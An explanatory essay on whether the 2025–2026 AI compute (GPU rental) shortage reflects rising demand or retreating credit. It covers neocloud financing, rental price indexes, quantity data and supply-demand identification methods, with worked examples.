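# Reading AI compute shortages: rising demand or retreating capital?

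## How AI compute is rented and financed, and why a shortage is ambiguous

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that work by the thousand in data centres. Many companies that need these chips rent them, usually by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour. "Rent" here means the price of a GPU-hour, not the price of buying the chip. Rents had been falling until late 2025. Then the rent on one-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip that serves as the market's benchmark, rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the market every month.

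By November 2026 people were drawing opposite conclusions from expensive and scarce compute. Some took it as proof of demand. They could point to Nvidia, which reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for its latest quarter, 110% more than a year before, and to CoreWeave, the largest company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Its chief executive had described its near-term capacity in August as "effectively sold out", as Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. Others saw a credit crunch, in which lenders had stopped funding new capacity and rents on existing chips rose because too few were being added. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* described a week in October when investors worried about the debts of young AI cloud companies. Elon Musk wrote that month that debt markets had "almost entirely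 shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and Feeley (2026) built a longer argument around this remark in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*. Musk was not a neutral observer, since his rocket company SpaceX had just borrowed about $40 billion for GPUs and he expected its weaker rivals to fail.

One price can support both accounts because of the way chips reach their users and the way owners pay for them.

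### From the chipmaker to the user

Nvidia designs the chip. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make it, memory companies supply the fast memory that goes beside it, and server makers build it into machines that typically hold eight GPUs.

The buyer of the server is often a hyperscaler, a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their chips out of their own cash flow, though Oracle, Meta and lately Google have begun to borrow, as Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) point out in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*. Another common buyer is a neocloud, a specialist company that buys AI chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. Neoclouds mostly rent their data centres. CoreWeave rented essentially all of the 49 in its network at the end of March 2026, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Many of the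 landlords are former bitcoin miners, who already had land and a grid connection.

An AI laboratory can also lease chips for its exclusive use. For Colossus 2, a data centre of Musk's AI company xAI, a separate company raises about $20 billion, buys the GPUs and leases them to xAI, according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an article from an investors' newsletter. SpaceX has a similar deal, in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments under a five-year lease, according to Morales's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (2026).

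With a neocloud, payments begin well before the chips do any work. The customer signs a contract and pays part of it up front, which for CoreWeave is 15–25% of the total value, by Data Gravity's reading of the company's listing documents. The neocloud adds money from its shareholders, places deposits on the servers and borrows the rest. It also leases a data hall, and several of CoreWeave's landlords required a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not. Once the servers run, the customer pays the agreed rate, and the neocloud uses that income to pay the landlord, the electricity bill and the lender. Even for a modest customer, renting 1,024 GPUs for four years at $3.25 per GPU per hour costs about $117 million. With the 25–30% down payment required of customers without a credit rating, that customer pays some $30 million before running its first job.

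Each party in this chain waits for the others. A lender wants to see a customer's contract. The customer wants to see that the neocloud has enough of its own capital to place deposits, and shareholders want to see the customer and the lender before they provide that capital. The landlord wants all of this settled before giving up the space. Nishball and colleagues call the three requirements (capital, a customer and a data centre) a trinity, and note that neoclouds do close deals, often with a private equity firm bringing the parties together. An outside observer sees the same result, fewer chips to rent, whichever part of the arrangement fails.

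### Who rents, and for how long

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market by contract length. The firm brokers some deals, so it knows the market well and has a stake in it, but the division is sensible.

Rentals of less than three months make up the short end. They include on-demand capacity, which a customer can start and stop at will, and spot capacity, which is cheaper in normal times because the provider can take it back. Short rentals suit developers with brief or irregular jobs, and are partly capacity that providers have left over. Providers rarely change on-demand prices, so the share of chips in use moves first and the price jumps later.

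Privately negotiated contracts of three months to about three years serve AI startups, smaller laboratories and inference providers, which run finished models for others. One-year deals absorb overflow demand from larger buyers, and SemiAnalysis regards them as the most sensitive gauge of how tight supply is. Inference providers prefer short contracts because they can't predict their demand far ahead. According to Nishball and colleagues, they would rather go without chips than sign for more than a year.

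The longest contracts are offtakes, in which one customer commits to most or all of a cluster's output for four or five years. The big AI laboratories dominate this part of the market. A single deal can cover 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the laboratory often has a say in the cluster's design. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to the laboratory. CoreWeave relies mainly on long commitments, and its *2025 Annual Report* shows the average contract length rising from four years to five within the year.

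The segments affect one another. In spring 2026, laboratories with huge offtakes of their own were also renewing old H100 clusters and signing shorter deals, which kept those chips from smaller renters. Neoclouds also prefer to sign five-year contracts because lenders prefer to finance them. By July 2026, Nishball and colleagues knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those asked for full payment in advance. A startup that finds everything "sold out" may therefore be facing lenders' preference for long contracts as much as a lack of chips.

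### Borrowing against chips and contracts

The modern chip-backed loan dates from August 2023, when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. The structure has changed little since. The neocloud sets up a separate company to own the chips and hold the customer's contract, so that the parent's other creditors cannot seize either if the parent goes bankrupt. Lenders then fund 70–80% of the cost, according to Nishball and colleagues, a share known as the advance rate or loan-to-value. The customer's contract is take-or-pay, meaning the customer must pay whether or not it uses the chips. The repayment schedule is short enough to clear the debt before the chips go out of date.

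Lenders set the size of the loan using the debt service coverage ratio, which is the project's cash income divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. They want a ratio of at least 1.3 in the early years, so a cluster that brings in $130 million a year after running costs can support debt payments of up to $100 million a year.

The name "chip-backed" is a little misleading, since lenders rely mainly on the customer's promise to pay. The spread, which is the interest a borrower pays above a benchmark rate, varies widely with the contract behind the loan. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against a contract with a hyperscaler, Meta, at 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark. A later loan against two customers with weaker credit cost 4.5 points, and another against three-year contracts cost 5.5. Data Gravity calls this close to a controlled experiment, because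 the borrower was the same and the hardware was similar. That is somewhat generous, since the loans closed at different times and credit conditions may have changed in between, but the gaps are wide and in the expected order. Small neoclouds without a strong customer reportedly pay 8 to 9 points. Data Gravity also searched CoreWeave's newest credit agreement for words such as "appraisal" and "residual value" and found none, which suggests that the lenders were not relying on the resale price of used GPUs.

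Growing this way requires a steady supply of new money. CoreWeave reported $3.1 billion of cash from operations in 2025, after paying most of its interest, but had $3.4 billion of loan principal to repay. It had to find the difference elsewhere, before buying any more chips.

When a customer is too weak financially to satisfy lenders, a stronger company can provide a backstop, a guarantee to pay if a borrower or tenant cannot. Hyperscalers have in effect done this for years by acting as intermediaries between neoclouds and AI laboratories. Google has guaranteed lease payments for the neocloud Fluidstack, and *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, suggests one aim may be to draw such companies towards Google's own chips.

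Nvidia's backstop for neoclouds puts a floor under the rent their chips earn. For about six years, Nvidia stands ready to rent the chips itself at prices fixed in advance, in return for a share of whatever the neocloud earns above the floor. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, the first-year floor is $3.68 an hour and the neocloud finds customers at $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If the neocloud finds no customers, its return is about zero but it can still repay its loans, and lenders base their calculations on that case.

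Nvidia also stands behind $105 billion of costs at a campus in Ohio for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but this backstop has limits. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, has clarified that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of compute are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). It cannot rescue a project that fails to get that far. The companies also depend on each other, since Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI leases Nvidia chips, and Nvidia guarantees the next round of building. Data Gravity argues that customers, lenders and guarantors are all relying on continued growth in AI demand, so their protections could fail together. Demand and finance are therefore not fully separate in this market, because some of the spending on GPU-hours is money that laboratories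 and startups have raised from investors.

### Demand, finance and physical limits

The demand curve for AI compute shows how many GPU-hours users would want at each rent. It slopes down because some users drop out as rents rise. The supply curve shows how many GPU-hours owners would offer at each rent, and it slopes up. It is steep in the short run because nobody can add a data hall in a month. The market rent is where the two curves cross.

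Suppose that at $2.00 an hour users want 100 units of compute and owners offer 100. If a popular new product raises demand to 120 units at that rent, the rent climbs until supply and demand match, say at $2.40 with 108 units in use. If instead demand is unchanged but lenders withdraw and owners offer only 80 units at $2.00, the rent again climbs to $2.40, this time with 88 units in use. Someone who sees only the rent cannot tell these cases apart. The quantity in use differs, but because this market grows almost every month, price and quantity have to be compared with the path expected beforehand. Even 88 units may be more than were in use a year earlier.

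A demand-led shortage occurs when buyers want more compute at given prices than forecasters expected. SemiAnalysis attributed the spring 2026 shortage to unexpectedly high demand, citing AI programming agents and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter.

A financing-led shortage is scarcity caused by lenders or investors withholding money from those who would add or buy capacity. Rents tend to rise when owners cannot borrow, because that limits supply, but they tend to fall when renters cannot raise funds, because that reduces demand.

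A physical supply limit is scarcity of chips, memory, power or buildings that money alone cannot relieve quickly. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned businesses not to expect a new chip-leasing scheme to remove suppliers' allocation queues. A physical limit raises rents and holds down quantity, just as a credit squeeze on owners does, so price and quantity together are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

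One cause can also lead to another, and the main cause can change over time. In January 2026 memory prices were soaring, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost. Expected profits on new clusters fell, so some operators delayed or dropped planned investments. Nishball and colleagues, who also work at SemiAnalysis, name data centres as the main bottleneck of 2025, chip production as that of early 2026, and financing as one of the most significant obstacles by July. Their firm sells advice to lenders in this market, so their claim about financing calls for some caution.

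In July 2026, the site ARPU responded to talk of overbuilding by arguing that rents should be collapsing if there were a large surplus of compute, whereas Amazon had just raised some reservation prices by 20%. This seems right as an argument against a general glut at that date, but it leaves open which kind of shortage there was. It also may not apply to later months. By early December, Faisal (2026) reported in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that brokers were describing startups reselling spare capacity while multi-year rents fell.

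A forecaster needs to know the cause of a shortage because each cause leads to a different future. If demand is behind the shortage and lenders are willing, high rents attract new capacity, rents ease when it arrives, and AI developers end up with more compute for training and for serving users. If lenders are holding back, high rents do not attract that capacity. Capacity a year or two ahead falls short of plans, companies without a strong balance sheet lose access first, and AI progress may slow to the extent that it depends on larger training runs and more experiments. Rents could stay high for a while, or drop suddenly if investors stop funding the renters as well. If the limit is physical, easier credit would mostly raise the price of the same chips and grid connections, and capacity forecasts should follow factory output and power delivery dates.

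## Which prices, quantities and queues to collect

A forecaster needs records of both rents and quantities to tell these causes apart, but no statistics office publishes either. Several private firms publish rent indexes, and exchanges have begun to use them as the basis for futures contracts (Wong and Graham, *The GPU compute index race begins*, 2026). The indexes often disagree about the level of rents and sometimes about their direction. Liu Xiaolei of Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese price-reporting firm, blamed such disagreements in China on inconsistent hardware, scattered deals, hidden transaction prices and quotes on different bases (Yicai Global, *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index*, 2026). The same problems occur elsewhere.

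### How the rent indexes work

SemiAnalysis publishes a monthly survey of one-year H100 contracts, which showed the rise of almost 40%, and an hourly composite, whose rules appear in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 index in May 2025 and has since added other chips. A third-party guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, describes Silicon Data's inputs as rental listings. Ornn, a younger data firm, uses only completed rentals, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is less prominent and is still labeled a draft in its disclaimer, but it gives every rule of the calculation.

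| Index | Price it records | Contract | Weights | Missing or odd prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, survey | Negotiated prices, as market participants report them | One year, 25% paid in advance | None; gives the 25th to 75th percentile | Analysts check answers against known deals |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Prices collected online, plus survey answers for the H100 | Mixed | Hyperscalers count most | Last price stays for a limited time; implausible jumps drop out |
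| Silicon Data | Listings | Spot and on-demand | Separate indexes for neoclouds and hyperscalers | Filters remove outliers and brief distortions |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Spot | Probably by volume | No new price until a deal closes |
| CF Benchmarks | Posted prices, hyperscalers excluded | On-demand | Equal per quote, at most 25% per provider | Last price stays for 24 hours, then drops out |

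SemiAnalysis's contract survey, which polls more than 100 market participants, is probably the best guide to what most compute costs. SemiAnalysis argues that most rental volume is under contracts of six months or longer, at prices that no website shows. Posted prices often move only after the contract market has shifted.

The survey has weaknesses too. Its headline figure for March 2026, $2.35, is the midpoint of a range from $2.00 to $2.70, which is slightly wider than the midpoint's whole rise since October. Participants also have a stake in the result. *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test* (Wong and Graham, 2026) cites past interest-rate benchmarks as a warning about this risk.

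Prepayment can hide a price rise as well. The survey assumes that customers pay 25% in advance, but by July 2026 some neoclouds wanted full payment up front. For a startup with a 12% annual cost of capital, paying the other 75% up front instead of monthly adds about 4.5% to the cost, or roughly 10 cents an hour at $2.35, without changing the quoted rate.

The composite index looks more modern, but it did not reflect the shortage. It fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the price in the one-year survey rose steeply. From February onwards, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as "sold out" instead of giving a price. The most likely reason the index stayed nearly flat is its heavy weight on hyperscalers, which seldom change their prices. Carrying old prices forward would have the same effect for as long as the carry-forward window lasts.

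Under CF Benchmarks' rules, a missing price can also push an index up. Suppose six providers ask $2.00, $2.50, $3.00, $3.00, $3.50 and $4.00, for an average of $3.00. The cheapest sells out and takes down its listing. A day later its old quote expires and the average rises to $3.20, though no provider has changed its price. Renters do now face higher prices, but the increase comes from stock running out.

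The rule for price jumps works in the opposite direction. CF Benchmarks excludes a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its previous reading, and readmits it once it is within 30% of the median of the others. If the median is $3.10, a provider that goes from $3.00 to $4.20 is left out until its rivals raise their prices too. This protects the index from typing errors, but it also excludes the first company to raise its prices sharply.

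### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026 a transaction index for H100s at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly because their samples and dates differ. The transaction index, probably Ornn's, gives larger rentals more weight. The advertised median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, so a tiny provider counted as much as a large one.

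That difference alone could produce the gap. If two large providers rent out 900 GPUs between them at $2.50, and five small ones rent out 20 each at $3.60, the average weighted by volume is $2.61 and the median listing is $3.60, even though every customer pays the advertised price. Discounts and listings that nobody accepts would widen the gap.

Advertised rents can understate what people pay, as they did for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip. In November, Silicon Data's index had it at $6.94, while Ornn's index of completed deals was about 31% higher, at $9.07 on 23 November, according to a Chinese-language news post, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026).

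One plausible reason is that prices were rising quickly. Ornn's B200 index had risen 48% since late August, so a listing may show an old price for a chip that is no longer available. New deals then close at whatever price the remaining owners can get.

Deal size can also affect a price index. SpaceX, which also rents out chips, had been charging about $15 an hour for small clusters of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. In November it cut that to between $10 and $12, roughly what Anthropic and Google paid in bulk. An index with many small, urgent deals would have included the premium for small clusters. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the deals.

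In May 2026, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64. The *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* guide takes this as evidence that Ornn's index covers a narrower slice of the market. That may be right, but Silicon Data's own head of research made the comparison, and a filter that removes "transient distortions" would also smooth out a real but brief squeeze.

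Contract length matters as much as method. GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), from a small price-tracking site, found that listed B200 rents fell 11.6% in the month to mid-April, to $5.88, while contract rents for the H100 were rising. It attributes the fall to customers moving into contracts, which left less demand at the venues that post prices. This explanation fits the sold-out market of that spring, but should be treated with some caution because Silicon Data's B200 index had risen 24% in March.

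The price gap between contract lengths changes over time, so a fixed discount can't convert one rate into another. In October 2025 the midpoint of the one-year H100 rate was $1.70, while on-demand rates ranged from $2.20 to $3.00. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, based on Silicon Data's estimates of future rents, that by April 2026 some companies were paying more than the then-current on-demand rate to secure chips for later.

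A forecaster should therefore compare each index only with its own past and never join two into one series. Weekly changes are unreliable even for a single chip. On 23 November Ornn's H200 index was 16% below its 11 November peak, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the H200 rose 14.7% in the week to 28 November. Monthly averages remove most of this noise.

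The choice of index can also determine whether a forecast is correct. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) covers a public question on the H200's rental price that resolves on the average of Ornn's index for that month. A forecaster who tracked listings instead could predict the market correctly and still get the question wrong.

### Adjusting rent for the quality of the chip

A B200 does far more computing in an hour than an H100, so their rents are prices of different goods. Quality adjustment divides the rent by the work the chip does. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor's blog post, gives about 12,305 tokens per second for the B200 and 3,000 for the H100. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The H100 therefore produces 10.8 million tokens an hour, which cost 27 cents per million at the hourly rent of $2.95 that EconoTimes reported for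 28 November. The B200 produces 44.3 million tokens an hour, which cost 21 cents per million at an hourly rent of $9.52.

The B200 cost more than three times as much per hour but about a fifth less per token. With Silicon Data's $6.94 instead of $9.52, the cost falls to 16 cents and the per-token advantage doubles, so differences between the indexes also affect any adjusted figure.

The performance ratio is uncertain because it depends on the model and number format. The B200 figure assumes FP4, a compact format that the H100 doesn't support directly. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, put the cost of running freely downloadable models on rented chips at 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens, assuming the chips are never idle. Basing the calculation on rented chips also reversed the hardware ranking.

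For its rental price index, Shanghai Metals Market converts several Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910B into a standard unit equal to one H100 in an eight-GPU server (*Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"*, 2026). This gives one price for a mixed market, but the price depends on conversion factors that the firm has to choose and revise.

An average rent over all chips mixes changes in rent with changes in which chips are on the market. Suppose a market has 90 H100s at $2.00 and ten B200s at $6.00, for an average of $2.40. A year later it has 50 of each, and both rents have dropped by 10%, to $1.80 and $5.40. The average has still risen by half, to $3.60. Tracking the rent of a single older chip avoids this problem, because an H100 in 2026 does the same work as an H100 in 2024.

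A second advantage of tracking H100s is that few operators still add them, so the stock changes slowly and a surprise in the rent is more likely to come from demand. The main complication is that old chips should get cheaper as better ones arrive. Before late 2025 most observers expected H100 rents to drop considerably, so even a flat rent would have been a surprise.

The price of one old chip isn't enough, however. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It rented for between $3.47 and $3.78 an hour in mid-June and $6.88 in late November, when the H100 rented for $2.95. The premium for the better memory had risen from perhaps a dollar an hour to almost four, and a forecaster with only the H100 series would have seen little of that change. Providers also differ in quality, so some low rents reflect worse service. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tests GPU clouds on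 networking, storage, monitoring and support.

### Quantities

Quantity data come out later than rent data and are cruder. The largest American listed companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their accounts, so a change in January may not appear in a filing until May.

**Chip shipments.** Nvidia reports about four weeks after its quarter ends, which makes its data-centre revenue one of the earliest hard figures. That revenue depends on prices as well as quantities and includes networking equipment, so growth of 110% doesn't mean 110% more chips. Dividing revenue by a price gives only a rough count, since Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* found asking prices from $399,999 to $682,000 for the same type of eight-GPU B300 server, and sale prices may differ. Nvidia also sells largely to server makers, so months can pass before a chip it has sold is available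 to rent. Its revenue excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

Cloud companies usually report **installed capacity** in megawatts of power. CoreWeave gives separate figures for active power, which is the capacity in use today, and contracted power, which also includes sites still to come. Headlines tend to use the larger contracted figure. Converting megawatts into a number of chips requires assuming a chip model. At 50 megawatts for 24,000 GB300 chips, each chip needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Older chips need less.

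**Utilisation** is the share of chips in use, and SemiAnalysis considers it the best high-frequency indicator in the on-demand market, where prices rarely move. Few companies publish it, and the published figures mostly count rented chips, whether or not they are doing any work. A provider could therefore report that it was full both in spring 2026, when renters refused to give up on-demand machines for fear of not getting them back, and in December, by which time some startups were reletting spare servers, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported.

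**Tokens processed.** Token counts are a closer measure of user demand, but they leave out training, and a large model's token takes more compute than a small model's. The most useful public figures come from Ramp, which manages spending for tens of thousands of American businesses but doesn't cover consumers. In the week to 15 November, its customers used 27.2% more tokens than a month earlier at an average price 11.2% lower, so their spending rose by about 12%, according to SpaceX资讯. The top 1% of companies account for roughly 80% of Ramp customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few large customers can move the total.

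Token prices cannot substitute for compute rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) showed the two moving in opposite directions during 2026. Better chips and software can make tokens cheaper while compute becomes more expensive. The average token price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, as does Ornn's token index, which weights by volume and counts only paid use.

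**Contracted backlog** is revenue that customers have promised but the company has not yet earned, reported in company accounts as remaining performance obligations. It is the best public measure of future demand, but it has two large biases. First, longer contracts increase the backlog without adding chips. A thousand GPUs rented at $3 an hour add $105 million on a four-year contract and $131 million on a five-year one. CoreWeave's average contract lengthened during 2025. Second, the same demand can be counted twice. When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud and resells to an AI laboratory, both companies can include the same GPU-hours in their backlogs.

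**Queues.** Lead times and advance bookings provide a quantity that the accounts lack. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all capacity due to come online until August or September, and that new Blackwell deployments would take until June or July. Such figures appear irregularly and come from people who sell compute, so a forecaster does better to add their own count. They could record each week how many of the 15 providers in the CF Benchmarks panel offer an H100 for immediate rent, and how many offer eight together.

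### A minimum data set

A forecaster without paid subscriptions can keep the following in one spreadsheet. Some Silicon Data and Ornn readings are available only through news reports, which are adequate for monthly values.

| Series | Public source | Frequency and delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contract rent | SemiAnalysis survey | Monthly, a few weeks | Wide range, interested participants |
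| H100, H200 and B200 spot rents | One listing index and one transaction index | Daily, but keep monthly averages | Different samples; small urgent deals |
| Providers with chips to rent now | Providers' own websites | Weekly, no delay | Listings without real stock |
| Nvidia data-centre revenue | Quarterly results | Quarterly, about four weeks | Mixes price with quantity |
| Active power, contracted power and backlog | CoreWeave and hyperscaler filings | Quarterly, up to 40 days (60 for annual reports) | Longer contracts, double counting |
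| Business token use, price and spending | Ramp | Weekly or monthly, days to weeks | American companies, a few large customers |

Each entry needs both the period it describes and the day it became public. Without the publication date, a later test of the method will use figures that nobody had at the time. "Sold out" should be its own entry in the rent column, because a blank cell or last month's price would hide the months in which the market was tightest.

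## Separating demand from supply by price and quantity together

The forecaster's spreadsheet lists a rent and a quantity for each period, but those two numbers do not show why the rent moved. Each observation is a point where a demand curve crosses a supply curve, and countless pairs of curves could cross at that same point. Economists call this the identification problem, and an early dispute about it concerned pig iron.

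In a 1914 book, the American economist Henry Moore found that the price and output of pig iron rose and fell together, and he presented this as a new, upward-sloping type of demand curve. Philip Wright reviewed the book a year later and suggested that Moore had found something closer to a supply curve. As Stock and Trebbi (2003) explain in *Who Invented IV Regression?*, Wright argued that demand for pig iron kept shifting, and the shifts traced out the supply curve. According to *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), he also said that ironmakers who believed Moore and quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices might lose faith in him.

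Working (1927) explained in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* that a line through observed prices and quantities generally resembles whichever curve, supply or demand, moved less. If supply shifts while demand stays fixed, the points lie along the demand curve. If both curves shift by similar amounts, the line matches neither.

H100 rents rose between October 2025 and March 2026 while the world's stock of AI chips was growing, so a plot of rents against the stock slopes upwards. Concluding from this that adding chips makes them more expensive would repeat Moore's mistake.

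### The sign test

A forecaster can partly separate demand from supply using only the slopes of the two curves. Price and quantity move together when demand shifts and in opposite directions when supply shifts. The sign test applies this rule to surprises, which are the gaps between what happened and the baseline path the forecaster expected beforehand.

| Rent against baseline | Quantity against baseline | What must have happened | What remains unknown |
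|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Above | Demand rose | Whether supply rose or fell |
| Below | Below | Demand fell | Whether supply rose or fell |
| Above | Below | Supply fell | Whether demand rose or fell |
| Below | Above | Supply rose | Whether demand rose or fell |

People who use the test often forget that a large enough rise in demand can hide a fall in supply. If rents and quantities are both higher than expected, demand must have risen, but lenders may also have cut off some builders in the same months.

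The best-known application is to American inflation. In *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco), Shapiro (2022) sorted more than 100 categories of consumer spending. He used ten years of data to predict each category's price and quantity for the next month. If both came in above the prediction, or both below, he called the category demand-driven for that month. If they missed in opposite directions he called it supply-driven, and if either was very close to the prediction he called it ambiguous. He used prediction errors because trends such as improving technology or an ageing population also move prices and quantities, and these don't represent a new shift in either curve.

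In April 2022 American inflation was 6.3%, compared with an average of 1.5% in the decade before the pandemic. Shapiro attributed 2.5 percentage points of the 4.8-point difference to supply and 1.4 to demand, and classified the rest as ambiguous. Excluding food and energy, supply and demand each explained about 45% of the difference.

In a longer working paper, *Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation* (2022), he also tested the method on events that economists already knew to be demand or supply shocks. Surprise increases in interest rates should reduce demand, and they did lower the demand-driven part of inflation. Cuts in oil supply raised the supply-driven part. This is decent evidence that the labels are informative. *Drivers of Wage and Employment Growth in Recent Years* (Dvorkin and Marks, 2026) extends the approach to the labour market.

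### Why signs alone leave a wide range

Shapiro's method assigns the whole price rise in a category to either supply or demand, although both usually shift. *Discussant remarks by Benjamin Beckers on 'Decomposing Supply and Demand Driven Inflation'* (2023) shows that this can affect the results. Beckers and his colleagues at the Reserve Bank of Australia had applied the method to Australian data and found that supply explained just over half of inflation at its peak in December 2022. When Beckers sorted only the unexpected part of each price change, demand became much more important. Much of the inflation in any quarter comes from earlier shocks that are still affecting prices, and the current month's label doesn't account for those.

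Economists who want to estimate the size of supply and demand shifts as well as their direction normally use a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the past values of all of them. The prediction errors are a mixture of underlying shocks. The researcher tries many ways of splitting the errors into shocks and keeps those that satisfy sign restrictions, meaning that every shock moves prices and quantities in the direction theory requires. Uhlig's *What are the Effects of Monetary Policy on Output?* (2005), the standard early example, fixed the direction in which prices, bank reserves and the interest rate respond to tighter monetary policy but left the response of output free. The estimated effect on output was ambiguous.

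Many ways of splitting the data into demand and supply shocks satisfy the sign restrictions. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2024), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, shows that whether these splits agree depends on the correlation between price surprises and quantity surprises. If the correlation is strongly negative, the points lie along a demand curve, so most of the movement must have come from supply. If it is near zero, the data are consistent with only demand shocks or only supply shocks. Signs alone can show which kind of shock caused most of the variation in prices only if the correlation is above about 0.71 or below about -0.71.

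American data fall short of that. The correlation was 0.47 for 1989 to 2023, and the paper could narrow the contribution of supply shocks to mid-2022 inflation of 7.4% only to between 1.3 and 3.4 percentage points. When the author left the pandemic out of the estimation period, the correlation dropped to 0.01 and the range widened to between 0.3 and 4.4 points. Unsurprisingly, experts still disagree about this episode. *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?* (Beckworth and Horan, 2025) attributes most of the same inflation to demand.

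Compute forecasters have only about five observations of quantity for October 2025 to December 2026, because company accounts come out quarterly. Each of Shapiro's equations has 24 coefficients for past prices and quantities, so five observations are too few to estimate such a model, or even a reliable correlation. Forecasters therefore have to set the baseline by judgement, and they need something other than the signs of the price and quantity changes to estimate the size of the shifts in demand and supply.

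### Measuring how far each curve moved

Two more numbers make it possible to calculate sizes. The demand elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which users cut their GPU-hours when the rent rises by 1%. The supply elasticity, η, is the percentage by which owners increase the GPU-hours they offer. Let p be the change in rent and q the change in quantity, both in natural logarithms, which have the advantage that successive changes add up. A 30% rise is 0.26 in logs. If d is the shift in demand and s the shift in supply, then

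- demand: q = d − εp
- supply: q = s + ηp

and rearranging gives

- **demand shift** = q + εp
- **supply shift** = q − ηp

The first formula adds back the GPU-hours that users gave up because the rent rose, and the second subtracts those that owners offered only because the rent rose. Solving the two equations for the change in rent gives p = (d − s) / (ε + η), so each shift contributes its size divided by the sum of the elasticities, with the sign reversed for supply.

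This example assumes a demand elasticity ε of 0.5 and a supply elasticity η of 0.2, which are illustrative values, not estimates. Over a year, rents rise by 40% and capacity by 30%. Every chip is rented, so capacity can stand in for quantity. The log changes in rent and quantity are p = 0.34 and q = 0.26, which give a demand shift of +0.43 and a supply shift of +0.20. At an unchanged rent, users would want 54% more GPU-hours and owners would offer 22% more. Both curves moved out, but demand moved further, so the shortage looks demand-led.

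This calculation also has a baseline, which is that nothing would change during the year. Few people would have expected that of AI compute. Suppose forecasters had expected capacity to rise by 0.40 in logs (49%) and rents to fall by 0.15 (14%) as new chips arrived. Capacity then came in 0.14 below expectations and rents 0.49 above. Putting these surprises into the formulas gives a demand shift of about +0.11 and a supply shift of about −0.23. With this baseline, supply explains roughly 70% of the surprise in rents, so the shortage looks supply-led.

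Both calculations use the same rents and chips. The first shows what changed over the year, and the second shows how the year differed from plan. A forecaster who wants to know whether the AI build-out is going to plan needs the second.

### How the verdict changes with the baseline and the elasticities

The next table keeps the actual outcome, the elasticities and the expected 14% fall in rents, and varies only the expected growth in capacity.

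| Expected capacity growth | Demand shift | Supply shift | Sign test | Larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.02 | Demand | Demand |
| 35% | +0.21 | −0.14 | Supply | Demand |
| 49% | +0.11 | −0.23 | Supply | Supply |
| 65% | 0.00 | −0.34 | Supply | Supply |

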